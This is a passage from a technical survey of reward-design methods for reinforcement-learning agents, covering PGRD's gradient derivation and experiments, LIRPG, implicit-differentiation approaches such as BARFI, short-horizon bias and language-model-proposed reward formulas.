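6. The agent updates its internal state, and the next step begins.

The softmax formula favours actions with high values but gives every action some chance of being chosen. PGRD needs this because if the agent always took the highest-valued action, most small changes in the reward would not change its behaviour, leaving no useful gradient to follow. A larger $\tau$ makes the agent choose high-valued actions more often. Sorg and colleagues call $\tau$ a temperature, but in the more common convention the temperature divides the values, so a higher one makes the choice more random.

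The gradient in step 4 is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The trace is a decaying sum of these gradients, so a reward can credit earlier actions as well as the latest one. With $\beta = 0.9$, an action gets full credit for the reward that immediately follows it and $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, for a reward five steps after that. A $\beta$ closer to 1 gives actions more credit for later rewards but also adds noise, because many of those actions had nothing to do with the reward. $\beta$ is separate from the discount $\gamma$ that the agent uses to plan.

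The agent plans to collect the agent reward, but of the two rewards, only the objective reward appears in step 5, which updates the weights. The term $\lambda\theta_t$ pulls the weights gently towards zero, which keeps them from growing without limit. Sorg and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the weights settle at an equilibrium, which is typically a local optimum.

### How planned values change with the reward

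The planner computes its values recursively, starting from the far end of the plan. Leaving out the internal state, which stays constant during planning, the values are

$$Q^0(o,a) = R(o,a;\theta),$$

$$Q^d(o,a) = R(o,a;\theta) + \gamma\sum_{o'} T(o'\mid o,a)\,\max_b Q^{d-1}(o',b),$$

where $T(o'\mid o,a)$ is the probability, according to the model, that action $a$ leads from $o$ to $o'$. At depth 0, the agent compares the rewards of its immediate actions and doesn't use the model. (The depths given earlier for the worm maze count one step more for the same amount of planning.)

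To see how the values change with $\theta$, differentiate both lines. The discount and the model don't depend on $\theta$, so the only difficulty is the maximum. Unless two actions tie for best, a small enough change in $\theta$ leaves the same action on top, and the maximum then changes at the same rate as that action's value. Writing $b^*(o')$ for the best action at $o'$ with $d-1$ steps of planning left, this gives

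$$\nabla Q^0(o,a) = \nabla R(o,a;\theta),$$

$$\nabla Q^d(o,a) = \nabla R(o,a;\theta) + \gamma\sum_{o'} T(o'\mid o,a)\,\nabla Q^{d-1}\big(o', b^*(o')\big).$$

This recursion has the same form as the planning recursion, so the agent can compute both in one pass through the same tree. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\nabla R$ is the feature vector $\phi$. The gradient of an action's planned value is then the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to encounter if it takes that action and then follows its plan.

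The result comes from Neu and Szepesvári (2012), *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, first presented in 2007. They needed the same gradient to find a reward under which a planner would imitate an expert. They also dealt with ties. If the reward's gradient never exceeds some bound $B$, the values of a planner without a depth limit can't change faster than $B/(1-\gamma)$ as $\theta$ changes. Because their slope is limited, the values have a gradient everywhere except on a set of measure zero. At those points, the recursion with any of the tied actions still gives a valid subgradient, a generalised slope that many optimisation methods can use.

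### The softmax gradient, and a slip in print

Step 4 also needs the gradient of $\ln\mu$. The logarithm of the softmax formula is $\tau Q(a)$ minus the logarithm of the sum over actions, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla \ln\mu(a) = \tau\Big[\nabla Q(a) - \sum_b \mu(b)\,\nabla Q(b)\Big].$$

The sum is the average gradient over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. An action becomes more likely when its value rises by more than this average.

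The formula printed in the 2010 paper leaves out $\mu(b)$, so it subtracts the total of the gradients instead of their average. This must be wrong, because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients with respect to $\theta$ must add up to 0. The probability gradients that the printed formula gives generally don't add up to 0.

The omission would matter in a program. Suppose two actions each have their own reward parameter and always earn the same objective reward. With the correct formula and no trace, the updates cancel on average. With the printed formula, the parameter of the less likely action falls faster on average, so the agent would grow increasingly certain of whichever action it already favoured. Neu and Szepesvári, whom the paper cites for the formula, include the probabilities. So do Sorg's dissertation and a later paper by the same three researchers, so the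 error is probably only in the printed text. A program based on the 2010 paper should use the form above.

### One update by hand

Take an agent at depth 0 with two actions, each with its own reward parameter. Both parameters start at 0, with $\tau = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, no trace ($\beta = 0$) and no pull towards zero ($\lambda = 0$). Each action has probability 0.5. The agent takes the first one and earns an objective reward of 1, so that

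$$\nabla\ln\mu(a_1) = (1,0) - \big[0.5\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(0,1)\big] = (0.5,\,-0.5),$$

$$\theta = (0,0) + 0.1 \times 1 \times (0.5,\,-0.5) = (0.05,\,-0.05).$$

The two rewards now differ by 0.1, and the probability of the first action rises to $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or about 0.525. If the action had earned no objective reward, the parameters wouldn't have changed, so when objective rewards are rare, most steps leave the agent reward as it was.

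Now let the agent plan one step ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$. According to its model, the first action leads to a state where every action has reward $\theta_3$, also 0 at the start, and the second action leads to a state with no reward. The planned values are $Q(a_1) = \theta_1 + 0.9\,\theta_3$ and $Q(a_2) = \theta_2$, with gradients $(1,0,0.9)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The same experience as before gives

$$\nabla\ln\mu(a_1) = (1,0,0.9) - \big[0.5\,(1,0,0.9) + 0.5\,(0,1,0)\big] = (0.5,\,-0.5,\,0.45).$$

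The first two parameters change as before, and $\theta_3$ rises by $0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.045$. The probability of the first action is now about 0.535.

The extra parameter can greatly reduce the experience the agent needs, because every action whose plan passes through that state now looks a little better, including actions in places where the agent has never earned anything. But $\theta_3$ rose because the model predicted that the first action would lead to that state, and it would have risen even if the action had really led somewhere else. Raising it still makes the first action more likely, as intended, but if the model is wrong, it may also change other plans in unhelpful ways that the agent needs further experience to correct.

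### Why a table of rewards can offset a wrong model

A planner with a wrong model misjudges what will follow each action. If the designer can set the reward separately for every observation and action, the reward can cancel each misjudgement. Let $C(o,a)$ be any set of scores that would produce the desired behaviour when put through the softmax formula, and set

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma\sum_{o'} T(o'\mid o,a)\,\max_{a'} C(o',a').$$

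The subtracted term equals what the planner adds when it looks ahead with model $T$, so the planned values equal $C$ for any $T$. For example, suppose a model leaves out a wall and predicts that walking into it leads to a square whose best score is 10. With a discount of 0.9, the planner adds 9 to the value of that move. If the move should have a score of 2, a reward of −7 brings its planned value to 2.

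Given suitable scores, the softmax formula can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and it can approximate any other policy as closely as desired. Planning therefore doesn't restrict what the agent can learn to do, however bad the model is. Sorg and colleagues prove this for planning without a depth limit. They call the extension to limited depth straightforward but don't give the proof.

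The proof shows that a suitable table exists, but PGRD may not find it, because a gradient method can stop at a local optimum. The table also needs an entry for every pair of observation and action. It needs 324 entries for Sorg's small foraging world, described below, and would be impractically large for a large world. Because the table depends only on the current observation, it can't produce behaviour that requires memory.

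Control engineers have a similar result for model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly uses a model to plan a short way ahead, applies the first action and plans again. These controllers minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that adjusting the cost of each planned step and the cost at the end of the plan can make such a controller follow the optimal policy for the real system, even if its model is wrong. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) derives a similar correction and warns that it is unreliable when the value function, which gives the long-run value of each state, is discontinuous or undefined.

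In practice, engineers are more cautious than these results might suggest. In *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) write that tuning a running controller for performance generally works only when the controller needs minor changes, and fails when the initial model is completely inaccurate. Their scheme, tested on a detailed simulation of a district heating network, leaves the controller alone while its performance stays statistically close to a record of good operation. If performance drifts too far, the scheme tunes the cost, constraints and model to improve it. If that doesn't help, the scheme fits a new model to fresh data and resets the tuned cost terms to zero.

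### Four experiments

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in three versions of a foraging world and on a simulated robot arm:

| Experiment | The agent's limitation | Trials averaged | Steps per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, learned model | Planning depth | 130 | 5,000 |
| Foraging, wrong model | A fixed model that leaves out the walls | 36 | 50,000 |
| Foraging, hidden worm | The agent can't see the worm from a distance | 260 | 5,000 |
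| Acrobot (robot arm) | Planning depth, in a continuous world | 80 | 50,000 |

The foraging world is a variant of the worm maze described earlier, on a 3-by-3 grid, in which one move in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction. The objective return is the average number of worms eaten per step. Sorg and colleagues tested planning depths from 0 to 6; at depth 6, the agent can always plan as far as the next worm. In each experiment, they compared PGRD with the same agent with its reward fixed at the starting value, which was the objective reward in every experiment except the one with the wrong model.

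For each depth in the foraging world, the reported PGRD results are the best from many combinations of the step size $\alpha$ and the trace setting $\beta$. In the first experiment alone, the best step sizes ranged from 0.00005 to 0.01. So although PGRD tunes the reward within one lifetime, its settings were chosen using many complete lifetimes in simulation. A designer with a single real run would have to guess them, and the published curves don't show how much a poor guess would hurt performance.

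#### A model learned from experience

In the first experiment, the agent sees both its own location and the worm's. It learns its model by counting how often each action leads to each outcome, and the model becomes quite accurate within about 1,500 steps.

Sorg and colleagues compared the full reward table with a compact reward that had only four features: the objective reward, a constant, and two versions of the patrol bonus from the earlier maze, one for locations and one for actions taken there.

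Tuning didn't help at depth 6, as expected for an agent that can already plan to the next worm. At smaller depths, agents with tuned rewards did significantly better than agents with the objective reward. Both kinds of agent were learning the same model, so improvement in the model can't explain the difference. For a given amount of experience, deeper planning gave better results with or without tuning.

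Agents using the table approached the best possible return at every depth. Agents using the compact reward approached it faster at depths 3 to 5, but levelled off below it at depths 0 to 2. The compact reward has four weights, and experience anywhere in the maze helps to set them. An entry in the table changes only when the agent, or one of its plans, reaches the observation and action for that entry.

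A bonus for places the agent hasn't visited recently is useful only if the planner looks far enough ahead to head for them. An agent that looks one step ahead can compare only nearby squares, so no choice of four weights will steer it to the right corridor every time. The table can instead assign a score to each move. A designer who picks compact features is therefore assuming that they suit the agent's planning depth, and further tuning won't help if they don't.

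#### A wrong model

In the second experiment, Sorg and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and a fixed model with no walls between the corridors. They started the table at small random values instead of the objective reward. With this wrong model, an agent that started from the objective reward explored so badly that it learned little about how to improve its reward.

Agents at every depth eventually reached the best possible return, as the representation result suggested they might. But Sorg and colleagues report that the bad model slowed learning by a factor of more than ten compared with the first experiment. The starting reward also changed between the two experiments, so the model may not explain the whole slowdown. Comparing depths within the second experiment gives better evidence of the model's effect. Deeper planning made learning slower, and the depth-0 agent, which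 doesn't use the model, learned fastest.

A table of rewards can thus correct for a bad model, but here planning with those rewards worked less well than not planning. An agent that relies on the wrong model first has to learn rewards that cancel the model's errors, while an agent without a model can learn directly which actions work best. If a designer knows that a model is this bad, replacing it or turning off the planner looks better than waiting for the agent to learn rewards that correct for it.

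#### A hidden worm

In the third experiment, the agent again can't see the worm until standing on it. Its learned model again doesn't account for where the agent has already looked, so it predicts worms at the ends of all three corridors, with probabilities based on how often the agent has found them there.

With the objective reward, planning hurt performance again, and agents that looked ahead ate fewer worms than the agent at depth 0. With the compact reward, PGRD improved the return at every depth, slightly at depth 0 and much more at greater depths, so planning became an advantage. Agents with the table did poorly because the right move depends on where the agent has already looked, which the table does not include.

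The model was wrong in both this experiment and the previous one, yet planning helped in the hidden-worm world and hurt when the model left out the walls. In the hidden-worm world, the model was still right about the walls and how the agent moves, so the planner could work out how to reach a neglected corridor. The model without walls was wrong about where the agent could move. The kind of error seems to matter more than the model's overall accuracy.

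#### Acrobot

Acrobot is a standard test problem in which a simulated two-link arm hangs from a fixed shoulder. The agent chooses among three torques at the elbow to swing the tip up to one arm's length above the shoulder. Each success earns an objective reward of 1 and resets the arm to hanging at rest. The agent has a perfect model, but the planner usually can't search far enough ahead to reach a success. The reward features include the objective reward, the joint angles and speeds, and the height of the tip.

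With the objective reward, agents at depths 0 and 6 performed about equally badly. PGRD improved both, and the depth 6 agent performed better in the end. Returns were still below one success every 400 steps, so the results are stronger evidence that tuning helps than that it solves the task. The height feature also made the task easier. Other researchers had already used height as an alternative objective, so PGRD only had to learn how much weight to give it.

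At depth 0, PGRD is the same as an existing policy gradient method called OLPOMDP, because each reward parameter then directly affects the score of an action. Comparing depths therefore also tests whether adding a planner to a policy gradient method helps. In these experiments it did, except when the model left out the walls.

### Extending the method to tree search

The planner in these experiments considers every action and every possible outcome, so its tree grows exponentially with depth. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) extended PGRD to two planners that sample only part of the tree. One, Sparse Sampling, draws a few random outcomes for each action. The reward does not affect which outcomes are drawn, so the gradient recursion works on the sampled tree with no approximation beyond the extra noise.

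The other planner, UCT, simulates a fixed number of paths and gives more of them to actions that have looked good so far. Changing the reward would therefore also change which paths UCT simulates. The extended method ignores this effect. For each action, it averages the discounted reward gradients along the simulated paths that begin with that action. Sorg and colleagues justify this by noting that the effect disappears as the number of paths grows.

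They tested the Sparse Sampling and UCT versions in small mazes with pits that send the agent back to the start. They compared tuned rewards with the usual remedy for short plans, adding an estimate of future value at the end of each planned path. They show that such an estimate is equivalent to potential-based shaping, which affects only the ends of a path. A general reward can also change the value of what happens in the middle, where sampling errors build up. With Sparse Sampling, the tuned general rewards beat the end-of-path estimates at every depth. With UCT, they led to near-optimal behaviour at every depth tested, up to 15. Sorg later applied the UCT version to the board game Othello.

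In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) replaced the hand-made features with a neural network. The network takes the last four screens of an Atari game as input and outputs a bonus for each action, which the agent adds to the change in score. The original PGRD gradient was too noisy for a network this large and could make its parameters diverge.

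Guo and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a running average of the objective reward, called a baseline, from each new reward before the update. In the two-action example above, without a baseline, an action that earns 1 becomes more likely even if the other action would also have earned 1. These changes cancel out only over many steps. With a baseline close to 1, each change is very small.

Guo and colleagues tuned the bonus for up to 5,000 games or a million steps, then froze it and tested it in 20 more games. The bonus significantly improved UCT in 18 of 25 games. In Q*bert, the average score rose from 2,706 to 47,599. Computing the bonus raised the time per decision from about 200 milliseconds to 300, so they also tested UCT without the bonus but with either twice the depth or twice as many paths. In 15 of the 18 games, UCT with the bonus still beat the better of these two. The comparison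 leaves out the time spent on tuning. The planner also had an exact copy of the game as its model, so the results show that PGRD can compensate for limited planning on a large scale, but not that it can compensate for a wrong model.

### Combining real returns with gradients from a model

Noisy policy gradients remain a problem for these methods. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the noise for a predictive controller that drives a racing car. They trained a neural network to set the weights in the controller's cost function based on the current situation, such as an approaching bend.

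A designer can train such a network in two ways. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, can treat the controller as part of the environment and learn from the returns the car actually achieves, but this takes many samples. The designer can instead differentiate through the controller's planning and improve the performance that its model predicts. This gradient is much less noisy, but it can point in the wrong direction if the model is wrong. Zarrouki and colleagues kept the achieved return as the objective and used the model's gradient only as limited guidance. On two racing simulators, with a deliberately inaccurate model in the controller, the combination matched PPO's best return with up to 70.6% fewer samples and beat training on the model's gradient alone by at least 54% in return.

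PGRD also differentiates through a planner, but it doesn't have the same bias. It uses the model only to calculate how a change in the reward would alter the agent's choices. That calculation remains correct when the model is wrong, because the agent plans with that same model. PGRD uses experience from the environment to judge whether those choices are good. A wrong model can therefore make PGRD very slow, as in the maze without walls, but doesn't make it optimise the return that the model predicts.

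The racing controller's weights change throughout a race, but the network that sets them stays fixed after training. By the definition used here, the network is therefore a fixed reward rule learned in a simulator, whereas PGRD can keep changing the reward rule for as long as the agent runs.

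## Tuning the reward while a learning agent trains

In PGRD, a change in the reward affects the planner's next choice. A learning agent uses its reward only to adjust its policy, a little at a time, and then acts on the policy. Its behaviour therefore depends on every reward it has received since the start of training. A change in the reward alters the policy only slightly at first, but the altered policy collects different experience, which the agent then learns from.

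Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy (no longer those of the reward) and $\eta$ for the parameters of the reward. If $g(\theta,\eta)$ is the average direction of a learning step and $\alpha$ is the step size, training repeats

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\, g(\theta_k,\eta).$$

Differentiating both sides shows how the policy depends on the reward:

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\eta} = \alpha\frac{\partial g}{\partial\eta} + \left(I + \alpha\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\right)\frac{d\theta_k}{d\eta}.$$

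The first term on the right is the reward's direct effect on the latest update. The second carries forward the reward's effect on all earlier updates, which produced the parameters that the latest update started from. Gradient methods for learning agents differ mainly in how much of the second term they keep.

### Back through a whole lifetime

Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, kept all of it. Their agent learns by a version of SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. It updates its estimates using the average value of the next actions under its current policy, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best one. It chooses actions with the softmax formula. The reward therefore affects the objective return through a series of smooth steps: it changes the agent's table of estimates, which changes the action probabilities, which change the return.

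The method runs one lifetime under a fixed reward and records it. It then works backwards from the last step, using the chain rule to add up how much each entry of the reward contributed to the objective return. It moves the reward a little in the direction that would have raised the return, then starts a fresh agent. Although the method follows a gradient, it changes the reward only between lifetimes.

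Dabney and Barto tested the method on three small grid worlds, starting each time from random rewards. In a three-room maze with a fixed goal, 25 lifetimes produced a reward that matched a shaping reward built from the optimal value function, which had taken 200,000 steps of Q-learning to compute. In Hungry-Thirsty, the method came close to the best reward from exhaustive search. It needed more than 100 lifetimes, but these took minutes to compute, while exhaustive search took hours. In the boxes world, it scored a total of 13,833 after 30 lifetimes, against 13,374 for the exhaustive-search reward. The two rewards are better treated as equal, because the lead is only 3% and agents using the new reward learned quickly in some layouts but failed to learn in others.

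In the maze, using the optimal value function directly as the reward worked no better than using random negative rewards, even though the function measures how good each state is. The agent spent most of its time at one state short of the goal, probably because it had found a loop that yielded a lot of reward.

Dabney and Barto also found that the gradients tended to explode or vanish, because each step back through the lifetime multiplies the derivative by the bracketed factor in the formula above, and thousands of such factors can make it enormous or tiny. In Hungry-Thirsty, a lifetime without any food gave no gradient, so they changed the reward by a partly random step instead. They also found local optima, with more of them in harder tasks. They suggested following the gradient back through only the last few steps, which would also allow the reward to change during a lifetime, but they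 didn't try it.

### LIRPG: the gradient through one update

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, took the shortcut to its limit. Their method, LIRPG, changes the reward after every update of the policy and keeps only the first term of the formula. The agent learns from the objective reward $r$ plus a bonus $b_\eta(s,a)$, which a neural network computes and a constant $w$ scales. One round goes as follows:

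1. The agent acts with its current policy $\pi_\theta$ for an episode, which is one trial of the task.
2. It updates the policy to raise the sum of both rewards:
$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\sum_t \left[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\big(r_i + w\,b_\eta(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$
3. The procedure differentiates that update with respect to $\eta$. It treats the old parameters $\theta$ as constants, and the objective reward doesn't depend on $\eta$, so only the bonus remains:
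$$\nabla_\eta\theta' = \alpha w\sum_t \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\left[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\,\nabla_\eta b_\eta(s_i,a_i)\right]^{\top}.$$
4. It estimates how the objective return $J_O$ would change with the new policy parameters. With $G_t$ for the discounted objective reward from step $t$ onwards,
$$\nabla_{\theta'}J_O \approx \sum_t G_t\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$
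5. It multiplies the two results together, by the chain rule, and moves $\eta$ a small step in the direction of the product.

Step 4 corrects for reusing data. The gradient concerns the new policy, but the episode came from the old one, since collecting a second episode each round would double the experience needed. Dividing by the old probability reweights the data, so an action that the new policy chooses 5% more often than the old one counts 5% more. This corrects for the change in how the agent chooses actions at each step, but not for the change in which states it reaches. This omission should matter little after one small update.

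The product in step 5 means that the bonus rises on steps that follow actions the agent should take more often, judged by the objective return, and falls on steps that follow actions the agent should take less often.

The two-action agent used earlier to illustrate PGRD can be turned into a learning agent by giving each action a policy parameter and a bonus, all starting at 0, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w = 1$. The agent takes the first action and earns an objective reward of 1. The policy parameters move to $(0.05, -0.05)$, and the probability of the first action rises to 0.525. A bonus of 1 for that action would have moved each parameter 0.05 further in the same direction, so the derivative of the parameters with respect to the bonus is also $(0.05, -0.05)$. Its dot product with the gradient from step 4, which is about $(0.5, -0.5)$, is about 0.05. With a step size of 0.1 for the reward,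 the bonus rises to 0.005. In PGRD the same experience raised the first action's reward by 0.05, ten times as much, because the reward affected the agent's choice directly rather than through a learning step of size 0.1.

#### Results on games and simulated robots

Zheng, Oh and Singh added LIRPG to A2C, a standard policy gradient method, and trained it on 15 Atari games with the change in score as the objective reward. They picked games that A2C plays well but learns slowly enough to leave room for improvement. They ran each agent five times per game, for 50 million steps per run. LIRPG beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. However, they tuned LIRPG's extra settings separately for each game, while A2C kept its defaults. A2C with a constant bonus for every step survived is a tougher comparison, since staying alive helps in most of these games, and LIRPG beat it on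 13 of the 15.

A second set of experiments used PPO on five simulated robots, with the objective reward delivered only every 20 steps, as a sum. LIRPG improved performance on four of the robots and worsened it on the fifth, the four-legged Ant. The experiments involved no tuning for each robot, so in that respect they are the fairer test.

In one experiment, the policy learned from the bonus alone, without the objective reward. It did about as well as with both rewards on three of the five robots, worse on one and better on one. A constant survival bonus alone would give a policy no incentive to walk forwards, so the learned bonus must have rewarded much of what the task required.

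LIRPG needs access to the agent's learning rule to differentiate it. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, simplified the update so that it needs only records of the agent's behaviour, and tested the result on both Q-learning and policy gradient agents. If an agent never earns any objective reward, LIRPG and Dabney and Barto's method have no signal for tuning its reward. Devidze's method addresses this by adding an exploration bonus.

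### What a single update leaves out

The main objection to LIRPG is that it favours rewards that help immediately over rewards that help later. In Fish-or-Bait, for example, the best reward for long lifetimes penalises eating worms, so the agent eats fewer worms for thousands of steps before it learns to fish. A method that evaluated the reward by the very next policy would measure only the drop in worms eaten, and would remove the penalty.

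The formula for $d\theta_{k+1}/d\eta$ gives the size of the error when training is close to its end point. Suppose each update closes a fraction $c$ of the remaining gap along some direction in the policy's parameters. The effect of a small, lasting change in the reward then builds up to $1/c$ times its effect on one update. A single update produces half of the eventual effect if $c$ is 0.5, but only 1% if $c$ is 0.01. A one-update gradient therefore underweights the slowly learned direction by a factor of 50 relative to the fast one. Following the gradient through 100 updates would capture 63% of the slow effect and practically all of the fast one.

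In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this problem and studied it for learning rates. When gradients are noisy, lowering the learning rate reduces the fluctuations and improves the score immediately, but it also slows progress in directions where the network still has far to go. In their experiments, automatic tuning that looked 100 steps ahead chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude, which sometimes made training very slow.

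The bias from looking only a short way ahead may affect rewards less than it affects learning rates. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) points out that researchers have observed this bias mainly in settings such as the learning rate, which affects how fast training approaches its end point but doesn't move the end point. Earlier work that tuned other kinds of settings through a single step had not reported significant bias. A reward does move the end point, so even a short look ahead can reveal something about where training is going. This could explain why LIRPG worked as well as it did on Atari. But the argument relies on experience with other settings, and it gives little reassurance when the useful reward makes things worse before it makes them better.

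### Training the reward over many lifetimes

Exploration is the clearest case of a temporary loss that leads to a later gain. Zheng and colleagues (2020) targeted this case by training a reward over many simulated lifetimes, and they describe LIRPG's objective as myopic.

Two separate horizons matter here. One is how much future objective return counts towards the reward's score, and the other is how many policy updates the gradient passes through. LIRPG counts return within an episode and passes through one update. Zheng and colleagues count the return over the whole remaining lifetime. They would also have liked to pass the gradient through the whole lifetime, but that can mean thousands of updates, so they stop after a fixed number. To cover the rest, they train a second network $V$ that predicts how much objective return the agent will collect in the remainder of its lifetime, and use

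$$G_t^{\text{life}} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V(\tau_{t+n}),$$

where $\tau_{t+n}$ is the agent's history up to that point. A reward that sends the agent somewhere informative can then get credit straight away, provided that $V$ has learned that such information pays off. The longer effects on the policy's parameters remain cut off. Lengthening that second horizon has a price of its own, since *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) confirms by experiment that differentiating through more updates reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier.

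The reward is a recurrent network that takes in the agent's history over all its episodes. In one test world, three objects had new values in each lifetime. Object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B was always bad, and C was always good or neutral. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in their first episodes and then return to whichever had proved better. In another world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before the swap, the reward began to penalise the object the agent currently preferred, which made the agent's policy more random and helped it to switch. The rule that produced these rewards was fixed by then, so its output changed only with the agent's history.

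To test the longer return horizon, Zheng and colleagues trained the same reward network on the return of single episodes instead. Performance fell in three of the four worlds, all of which require the agent to try uncertain objects. If the agent tries A and finds it bad, that episode has a poor return, so the single-episode objective discourages the attempt even though the knowledge would help in every later episode. This is the most direct evidence that short horizons harm learned rewards as well as learning rates, but it comes from small grid worlds that the researchers designed to require such exploration.

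The reward that Zheng and colleagues trained also helped agents unlike those used in training. These included Q-learning agents, which learn in a different way, and agents whose movement controls were reversed or extended with diagonal moves. The reward transferred because it depended on what the agent reached, not which action it took. When the agent stayed the same, RL², a rival method that transfers a trained policy instead of a reward, did better because its agents could already find their way around. Learning a reward is therefore most useful when the next agent will differ from those in the simulator.

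### Differentiating the trained policy

If an agent trains until its policy settles, the designer can get the reward's full effect without following the updates one by one. Once training has converged, $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k$, and the two derivatives in the formula are equal as well. Solving for them gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial\eta},$$

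where $\theta^*$ denotes the settled policy's parameters. The right-hand side depends only on the final policy. The method needs no record of how training got there, and the number of updates no longer matters.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, built a method called BARFI on this idea, known as implicit differentiation. The matrix they have to invert has a row and a column for every policy parameter, so they approximate its inverse with a series. In the notation used for the updates,

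$$-\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1} = \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(I+\alpha\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\right)^{k},$$

which holds when each update shrinks the remaining gap in every direction. Keeping only the first term of the series gives back $\alpha\,\partial g/\partial\eta$, the quantity that LIRPG uses. Every further term adds the effect carried over from one more update. The implicit method therefore still involves a choice of horizon, but a longer one costs only extra arithmetic at the final policy, with no extra memory for past updates.

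In BARFI, the designer supplies an objective reward and an auxiliary reward that expresses a rough idea of what might help. The agent's reward combines these with a learned correction, using weights that can differ from state to state. BARFI also learns the agent's discount factor and penalises high values of it, which favours rewards that give the agent quick feedback on its actions. Training resumes from the previous policy whenever the reward changes, so the agent goes through one long run and settles again after each change.

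Gupta and colleagues tested it on CartPole and MountainCar. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and can score up to 500. In MountainCar, it must rock an underpowered car out of a valley, and the best score is close to 1. The agent received auxiliary rewards for agreeing with a good policy, for agreeing with a bad one, or, in one case, for going fast.

| Agent reward | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, bonus for speed |
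|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Sum of both rewards | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based version | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With good advice, adding the two rewards works as well as BARFI or slightly better. With bad advice on CartPole, the sum fails completely, while BARFI loses about 5% of the possible score. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would accept that loss. The potential-based row looks strange because these auxiliary rewards depend on actions, and the guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only potentials that depend on states. With a discount below 1, the formula takes away slightly more reward than it gives whenever the agent keeps following the advice, so it penalized good advice and made bad advice helpful.

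On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the auxiliary reward was a penalty for effort. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times larger, agents trained on the plain sum of the primary and auxiliary rewards stopped learning, but agents trained with BARFI still learned. A version of BARFI that stored and differentiated the whole sequence of updates also learned, but it needed more memory and computation as the number of updates grew.

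The weak point is the assumption that training converges. *From Data to Rewards* (2025), which also applies implicit differentiation to a learned reward, calls convergence plausible for any modern optimiser. That seems optimistic for reinforcement learning, where designers often stop training when the budget runs out. Training could also converge to any of several policies. The formula follows one of them as the reward changes, and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) has to assume explicitly that it can keep to one solution.

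Even when the assumption holds, the formula describes only the final policy. It doesn't account for how soon the agent reaches that policy or how much objective reward it earns on the way, except indirectly through BARFI's penalty on the discount factor. This hardly matters for an agent that trains in a simulator, but a short-lived agent like the ones in Fish-or-Bait may never reach the final policy.

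### Training a model to propose rewards

Recent researchers usually describe the problem as having two levels. At the inner level, the agent learns from its reward, and at the outer level, a procedure adjusts that reward to raise the objective return. Much of their effort goes into avoiding the difficult derivatives. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not need the matrix of second derivatives that implicit differentiation requires. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method that uses no derivative across the two levels. A second reinforcement learning agent watches the first, chooses its extra rewards, and learns from how much objective return the first agent then earns.

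The most thorough recent test of a two-level method comes from Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*. Their method, DERL, also treats choosing a reward as an action to learn by trial and error. A small language model, the proposer, writes eight reward formulas. Each formula trains a separate agent, which is itself a language model, and the agent's success rate $v_i$ on a set of validation tasks becomes the score of formula $i$. The proposer then becomes more likely to write formulas that scored above the average of the eight:

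$$A_i = \frac{v_i - \bar v}{\sigma_v},$$

where $\bar v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores, and $A_i$ sets how strongly the update favours or discourages formula $i$. In Eureka the language model never changes, and each round only adds text to its instructions. In DERL the results of every trial change the proposer's own parameters.

The formulas combine four signals. For household and science tasks, one signal is whether the agent succeeded, and the others score how well its actions matched their stated purpose in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One formula that the proposer found was

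$$g_1 + \frac{g_2\,g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3},$$

which rewards success and good early steps but subtracts a little for a high score in the last third.

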